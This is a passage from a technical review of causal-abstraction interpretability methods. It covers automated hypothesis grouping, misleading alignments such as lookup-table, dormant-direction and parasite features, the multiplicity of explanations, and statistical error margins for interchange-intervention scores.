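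4. Leave any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

At layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single models when the threshold was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%. The researchers also trained GPT-2 small on logical formulas such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, one combination covered 75% of the inputs, while its members covered at most 50% each. Another covered 88%, with each member covering less than half.

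Some of this improvement is automatic. The algorithm starts with the largest group that any single model can cover, so a combination can't cover less than its best member. It also scores only swaps within a group, so splitting the inputs leaves fewer swaps to test. The algorithm outputs a list of which inputs go with which model, but no rule that explains the assignment, and people still have to write all the candidate models.

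### Starting with one hypothesis

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues start with a single hypothesis and try to find out what distinguishes the inputs on which it works. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a place in the network that might carry the variable, using DAS or a similar method.
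3. Swap the activations at that place between every pair of inputs, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. Then search for large groups in which nearly all pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

If $E(C)$ is the number of links within a group $C$, the group's density is

$$\rho(C) = \frac{2\,E(C)}{|C|\,(|C|-1)}$$

Li and colleagues require a density of at least 0.98, so up to 99 of the 4,950 pairs in a group of 100 inputs can fail.

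Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group densest. It saves the largest group it finds, removes those inputs and starts again. The swaps also take a lot of computation, since 512 inputs require 261,632 swaps for a single place in the network.

The classifier tests whether the split is due to more than chance in the sample. It can use human-labelled properties or sparse autoencoder features, and the ones it relies on may suggest what the hypothesis is missing.

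### Finding a missing variable

Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small after training it to judge sequences of six tokens. Three conditions determine the answer:

- $o_1$: the third and fifth tokens differ.
- $o_2$: the first and last tokens differ.
- $o_3$: the second and fourth tokens match.

The answer is true when ($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$ is true. The network was trained only on sequences and answers, and reached 99.7% accuracy.

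The starting hypothesis deliberately included only the final answer, with no intermediate steps. DAS found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, and also found an earlier place, in layer 7, where the IIA was about 78%. When the inputs were grouped by their swaps at this earlier place, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other.

This is what one would expect if the earlier place carried only $o_3$. Each condition is true half the time, which gives four kinds of input:

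| "$o_1$ and $o_2$" | $o_3$ | Answer | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | 37.5% |
| false | true | true | 37.5% |
| true | false | true | 12.5% |
| true | true | true | 12.5% |

Suppose the base is "a b c d e f", where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, and the source is "a b c d c f", where it is false. $o_3$ is false in both. Under the hypothesis, the swap copies the source's answer, so the output should be "false". But if the place carries only $o_3$, the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "true".

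When the two inputs have the same value of "$o_1$ and $o_2$", the swap gives the predicted answer. When the values differ, it does so only if $o_3$ is true in the source. The expected IIA is therefore 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 81%, close to the observed 78%. A location that carried no information would score about 53%.

The failures thus point to a missing variable, $o_4$ = "$o_1$ and $o_2$", which the network combines with $o_3$. The useful evidence comes from the group where $o_4$ is false, because the answer there varies with $o_3$, and from the failed swaps between groups. When $o_4$ is true, the answer is always true, so every swap within that group should leave the answer unchanged, and the hypothesis would pass whatever information that place in the network held. Requiring some swaps to change the answer, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021, would have excluded this group,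 but the new algorithm has no such rule.

Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure for $o_4$. DAS found it almost perfectly at one place in layer 7 and less well at an earlier place in layer 5. They grouped the inputs by their swaps at the earlier place and found a group in which $o_1$ was always false, so they concluded that $o_4$ is built from $o_1$ and $o_2$. Agreement within this group is also trivial, because $o_4$ is false whenever $o_1$ is. Better evidence comes from a direct search, in which DAS located $o_1$ at the same place in layer 5 and $o_3$ at the place from the first round.

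### Distinguishing equivalent formulas

The formula "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)" gives the same answer as the original for every input, so accuracy can't show which formula the network uses. The average IIA doesn't distinguish them well either. If the place in layer 7 carried "$o_1$ or $o_3$", the first hypothesis would have an expected IIA of 75%. The observed 78% is about halfway between this and the 81% expected if the place carried $o_3$.

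The two formulas predict different groups, though. If the alternative formula were correct, the inputs would split by whether "$o_2$ or $o_3$" is true, and the answer would always be false in the smaller group. The actual split followed "$o_1$ and $o_2$", and the answer was always true in the smaller group. This supports the original formula, as Li and colleagues conclude.

The researchers' method recovers a hypothesis "from scratch", as they describe it, only in a limited sense. One of their classifiers used the truth values of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, which they had defined when they created the task. Another used sparse autoencoder features and made largely the same predictions, so the network's activations contain the distinction. But without the list of conditions, someone would still have to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

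### Who loves pie?

The next test used a task for which people had already worked out hypotheses by hand. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to find the name that goes with "pie". Earlier studies with two or three such clauses suggested that models use position, locating "pie" in the second clause and retrieving the name from there. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that this account fails for longer lists and proposed two additional mechanisms.

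In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find its partner, while in the reflexive mechanism it uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer. The reflexive mechanism follows from the order in which the model reads. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before it has seen "tea", so it can't attach "tea" to "Tim" for later use.

To distinguish the three mechanisms, the researchers designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one pair, the base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

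| What the swap carries from the source | Answer to the base question |
|---|---|
| the position of the clause (second) | jam |
| the person in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| nothing | tea |

When Gemma-2-2B was given lists of 20 clauses, position determined its answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms had more influence in the middle, and many of the remaining answers there came from clauses near the right position. The pattern was similar across nine models.

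A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" predict the same result in this test, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used a source whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the base. If the swap copied the answer itself, the model should output "cod". It didn't output "cod" when they made the swap just before the model retrieves the answer, but it did when they made the swap one layer later. This is good evidence for a pointer separate from the answer.

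They then combined the mechanisms in one causal model. If $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses chosen by position, word and pointer, the score for the candidate in clause $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve around the chosen position, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single clause. The researchers fitted the weights and widths to the results of swaps, then compared the combined model's predicted probabilities with Gemma's on held-out combinations of clauses. The combined model's similarity score averaged 0.95, where 1 means identical. A model that always chose the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by giving every clause the same probability.

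For lists of ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer", Li and colleagues gave their method only the position hypothesis. Only 24% of all input pairs had links. The method separated questions about the first three clauses and the last, where the hypothesis mostly worked, from questions about the other six. On new inputs, a simple rule based on these positions selected a group with an IIA of 90%. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features selected a group with an IIA of 98%.

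The method therefore found where the position hypothesis fails without anyone inspecting the results for each position, but it did not find the lexical or reflexive mechanism. In the logic task, the property that separated the groups was the missing variable. Here it was the clause's position, which the hypothesis already included. Finding out what the model does in the middle of the list would still require new hypotheses and specially designed prompts.

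### The language of a city

The final test used the attribute benchmark from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). If a method has correctly found the part of the activation that represents a city's continent, copying that part from Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia", while copying it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The benchmark scores the first effect as Cause and the second as Iso (for isolation).

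Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which also penalises changes to the other attributes. For an attribute $A$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$$

On Llama2-7B, this raised the average of the two scores from 56.5% to 60.1% for entities that were not in the training data, and from 57.3% to 65.6% for new prompts. Sparse autoencoder features scored less than 50% in both settings. But some attributes remained hard to separate. For all five methods that trained on labelled examples, changing a city's country tended to change its language too.

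Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to look for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. For cities not used in training, the IIA was only 14.3%. Their method found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The remaining cities formed a group with a very low IIA. They conclude that multi-task DAS lost most of the information about language in protecting the other attributes.

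Swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so even directions with no effect on the answer would score well. The 98% scores are therefore not evidence that the chosen directions represent English or Spanish. The groups do show that the alignment mostly fails when a swap has to change the language, but they don't show whether a better alignment exists or whether the causal model needs a different variable, such as one that combines country and language.

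### What the method still needs

Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured search rather than a general solution, because someone must first define the task and propose a hypothesis. Their experiments also used simple hypotheses, mostly with a single variable. With several variables, two inputs are linked only if swapping each variable works in both directions. If each swap independently works 95% of the time, two inputs would be linked about 90% of the time with one variable, but only 74% with three and 60% with five, far below the 98% required for a group.

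Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the groups to guide an automatic search over candidate variables and ways of combining them.

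## When does a hypothesis pass its tests and still mislead?

An automatic search keeps whichever hypothesis scores best, so any weakness in the test affects which hypotheses it keeps. Some weaknesses are fairly easy to check for, such as an average IIA that can hide inputs on which a hypothesis fails, or a language-model agent that may repeat a published answer from memory. It is harder to detect a hypothesis that passes nearly every interchange intervention but describes a computation the network doesn't perform.

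### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS aligns variables with a network by rotating its activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Networks seem to represent some quantities in nonlinear ways, which gives researchers a reason to try more flexible alignments. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the alignment can be any reversible function. In that case, some alignment matches any network to any algorithm for the same task, provided that five assumptions hold:

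1. The inputs form a countable set, as finite strings of text do.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to hold all the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

As a rough illustration, suppose an adding network gives every triple of numbers its own activation vector. An unrestricted alignment can map each vector to two parts, the value of $S = a + b$ and a code that identifies the input. Swapping $S$ from (4, 5, 8) into (1, 2, 3) produces the combination "$S = 9$, input (1, 2, 3)". No real input produces this combination, because $S$ is 3 for (1, 2, 3). The alignment can therefore map it back to a vector for which the network outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts. It can do the same for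 $T = b + c$, using a vector for which the network outputs 14. Because the alignment is in effect a lookup table of the right answers, both hypotheses score 100% whatever order the network adds in.

The proof shows that such an alignment exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. The researchers therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignments. On the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, the most flexible alignment reached an IIA of over 80% on a small network with random weights. On the trained network, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the variables are, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear alignments.

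The results for language models were more extreme. For the indirect object task, the hypothesis had a single variable recording whether the two names appear in the same order both times. Nonlinear alignments scored 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also matched the hypothesis to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect from the start.

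One response is to allow only rotations. The rotations' scores roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. But this restriction would miss any variable the network stores nonlinearly. The researchers also have no formal argument for preferring rotations. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may partly learn the task themselves.

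The other reply is that an alignment must work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the nonlinear alignment's IIA was low, as one would expect of a lookup table. It had done well on new sentences that reused the training names, so an ordinary random split isn't a strict enough test.

### Dormant directions

Rotations can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how a patch can activate a pathway that the network normally leaves unused. The patch replaces the part of the base activation $h_b$ that lies along a direction $v$ with the corresponding part of the source activation $h_s$:

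$$h' = h_b + \big(v^{\top}(h_s - h_b)\big)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the source and base prompts, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second, but it is zero on both prompts. If the source activation is (1, 0) and the base is (−1, 0), replacing either base coordinate alone with its source value leaves the answer unchanged. Patching along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer can change as if the network had stored the variable along the diagonal.

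Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside MLP layers because these layers have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, which leaves many combinations of neurons with no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, they used DAS to find a direction that seemed to encode the position of a name, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known indirect object circuit. They also used DAS to find another direction for the same information, and further experiments confirmed that one. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

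They test for a misleading direction by repeating the patch with only the part of $v$ that the next layer can read. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original result an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this test also rejects correct explanations. Its example is a toy network from the original paper, with three hidden units that hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$, so the third unit carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third unit changes the output to 5. But the part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part gives only 1.8.

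This counterexample works only if the readable part keeps its length of 0.45, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to 1. They expect rescaling to make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network the rescaled patch gives an output of 5, so the test would accept the third unit. It would also accept the misleading direction, an equal mix of the first two units, because the output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

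Their more general point, which doesn't depend on it, is that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a real representation may include such directions. They also point out that the directions Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layers had an IIA of only 0.0% to 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch moved the logits towards the other name. Requiring a high IIA would have ruled out these directions.

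### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found misleading alignments that do have strong effects. A parasite feature reads one property of the input and uses it to change an unrelated property of the output. They showed this with a rule that no competent language model follows, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

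A swap through any linear alignment has a direction $r$ that it reads from and a direction $w$ that it writes to:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r^{\top}(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

A general linear map lets the direction a swap reads from, $r$, differ from the direction it writes to, $w$, whereas a rotation forces them to be the same. Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for men and 1 for women, and the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. The base is "the man" at (−1, −2), and the source is "the woman" at (1, −2). With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 3)$, the swap gives (−1, −2) + 2 × (1, 3) = (1, 4), so the verb becomes plural. Swapping between two men at the same point changes nothing. Both results match the false hypothesis that gender controls verb number, although the two are unconnected in the network.

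In this example, a rotation that mixes the two coordinates equally gives (0, −1), so the verb stays singular. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear alignment exists whenever the network has both directions and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

In their experiments, they added very little flexibility to DAS, following the rotation with a linear map on two coordinates. On sentences not used in training, this alignment gave gender strong control over the verb in Pythia-1B. In Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 at the best layer, compared with about 8 for the rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation alone multiplied them by about 13, so ordinary DAS can find this nonsensical feature too.

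A second experiment tested a more plausible variable, the carry in Llama-3.1 8B. Rotations had reached an IIA of only 65% for it, and the more flexible alignment did much better. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the same kind of alignment to make the carry worth amounts other than 10. If 27 + 64 receives "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should normally fall from 91 to 81, but an alignment trained to treat the carry as 7 should produce 84. For every amount from 1 to 9, these alignments produced the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time, so the flexible alignment's success doesn't show that Llama stores a carry, even in a more complicated form.

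Two further checks support the conclusion that the carry alignment is parasitic. In the two-dimensional space it uses, sums with and without a carry differ along one diagonal, while the answer changes along the other. In real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce the matching verbs. Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though other parts of the network may have compensated. Llama could still store a carry in a nonlinear form.

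Testing on new words doesn't solve this problem. In prompts such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", Llama should judge the sentiment from the adjectives. The researchers trained an alignment to make this judgment depend instead on whether the noun is about food or entertainment. The alignment still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives that weren't used in training. The lookup-table alignments failed on new names, but a parasite feature can generalise because the directions it connects exist in the network.

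### Many explanations of one small network

Even when the alignment isn't misleading, more than one hypothesis may pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to check exhaustively. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

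Working from the bottom up, the researchers found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. Working from the top down, they tested only two algorithms and found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, with at least one for each algorithm.

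Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR may exaggerate the problem, because a task with four possible inputs allows few distinct tests. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

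The researchers doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve this, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. One alternative is to require a justification for leaving out the parts of the network that an explanation ignores. Another is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Accepting several may be enough for steering a model, but not for finding out which algorithm it uses. If the goal is to identify the algorithm, a generator that stops at its first perfect score would be choosing arbitrarily.

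### Keeping the best of many hypotheses

Automation adds a statistical problem, because a program can test far more hypotheses than a person would. Suppose a generator proposes 100 hypotheses, each with a true IIA of 60%, and tests each on 100 randomly chosen swaps. A single hypothesis has a 2.5% chance of scoring 70% or more by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

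$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{100} \approx 0.92$$

The best hypothesis will typically score about 72%, but on 100 new swaps it would score about 60% on average. Trying many layers and token positions and reporting the best result inflates scores in the same way.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, presents a method (CIF) for attaching valid error margins to such scores. It first requires a precise statement of which inputs and interventions the score covers. For $n$ randomly chosen swaps and an error rate $\delta$, a simple margin is then

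$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Choosing the best of $K$ hypotheses requires replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/K$. With an error rate of 5%, 100 hypotheses and 100 swaps each, the margin is 20 percentage points, so a winning score of 72% is compatible with a true value from 52% to 92%. More swaps fix this with fairly little extra compute. A margin of 5 points takes 738 swaps for one hypothesis and 1,659 per hypothesis for 100, because the required number of swaps grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses.

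### Stopping early and looking for failures

That formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. Someone who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good is more likely to get a good score by chance. CIF therefore uses margins that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the researcher can stop at any point.

The more efficient version works like a series of bets. For each possible true value $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that $m$ is wrong. If $B_t$ is the result of swap $t$ (1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement) and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, the gambler's money after $n$ swaps is

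$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)\big)$$

If $m$ is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. CIF therefore rules out any value of $m$ for which the gambler reaches 20 units. Suppose $m$ is 90% and every swap agrees. With the largest bet CIF allows, $\lambda_t = 0.5$, the money grows by 5% per swap and passes 20 units after 62 swaps.

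CIF also allows a search to concentrate on likely failures. Suppose a hypothesis fails on one kind of swap, which makes up 10% of the intended test, and passes on all the others, so its true IIA is 90%. If the search picks that kind 37% of the time, the plain average is 63%. CIF corrects this by weighting each result by its intended frequency divided by its actual frequency. Each failure then counts 0.10/0.37 = 0.27, which brings the estimate back to 90%. To keep the weights from becoming too large, CIF always draws a fixed share of swaps from the intended test.

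Asiaee tested the method on simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. One version, which kept half the neurons in a layer, agreed with the full network in 99% of tests. The betting method took 64 tests to establish that the true figure is at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler margins. In simulations that included repeated checking, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. Concentrating on likely failures did not clearly reduce the number of tests. Showing that another version's score was below 70% took a median of 118 tests with a search that learned from past failures and 88 with ordinary sampling.

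The 99% figure came from interventions in which each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped. When that chance was 50%, the same simplified network agreed only 69% of the time. An error margin can't show which of these tests is the right one. It also can't reveal a parasite feature, since an alignment that treats the carry as 7 would pass with a high score and a narrow margin. Asiaee says that CIF measures a score reliably but doesn't establish that the explanation is correct.

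The basic guarantee also covers only a hypothesis fixed before the test. If a generator revises a hypothesis after seeing which swaps failed, the revised version must be tested on new swaps, because the generator used the old results to revise it.

### Choosing the checks

No single check would catch all these failures, and some checks miss the very cases that others catch.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
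|---|---|---|
| Test on new names or words | alignments that act as lookup tables | parasite features, as in the sentiment task |
| Allow only rotations | perfect scores on untrained language models | dormant directions and some parasite features |
| Repeat the search on a network with random weights | alignments that do the task themselves | features built from directions that only a trained network has |
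| Test hypotheses known to be false | alignments that would fit almost anything | a plausible rival that nobody proposes |
| Remove the part said to carry the variable | parts the network doesn't need | parts whose role another component can take over |
| Use new swaps and correct for the number of hypotheses | winners that were merely lucky | every fault in the alignment itself |

Known-false hypotheses are especially useful for an automatic generator because a program can produce them in large numbers. If a hypothesis with a carry worth 7 scores as well as one with a carry worth 10, the score is no evidence for the carry. The false versions must go through the same search, with the same freedom to choose layers and alignments, or the comparison will favour the hypothesis being tested. When two plausible rivals both score well, the next swaps should be ones where they predict different answers.

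Testing an alignment on a task that was not used to fit it also helps. A parasite feature for the carry has been fitted only to produce the right changes in two-digit addition. By contrast, Feucht and colleagues successfully swapped sums between arithmetic and questions about months, which would be hard to explain as a product of the search.
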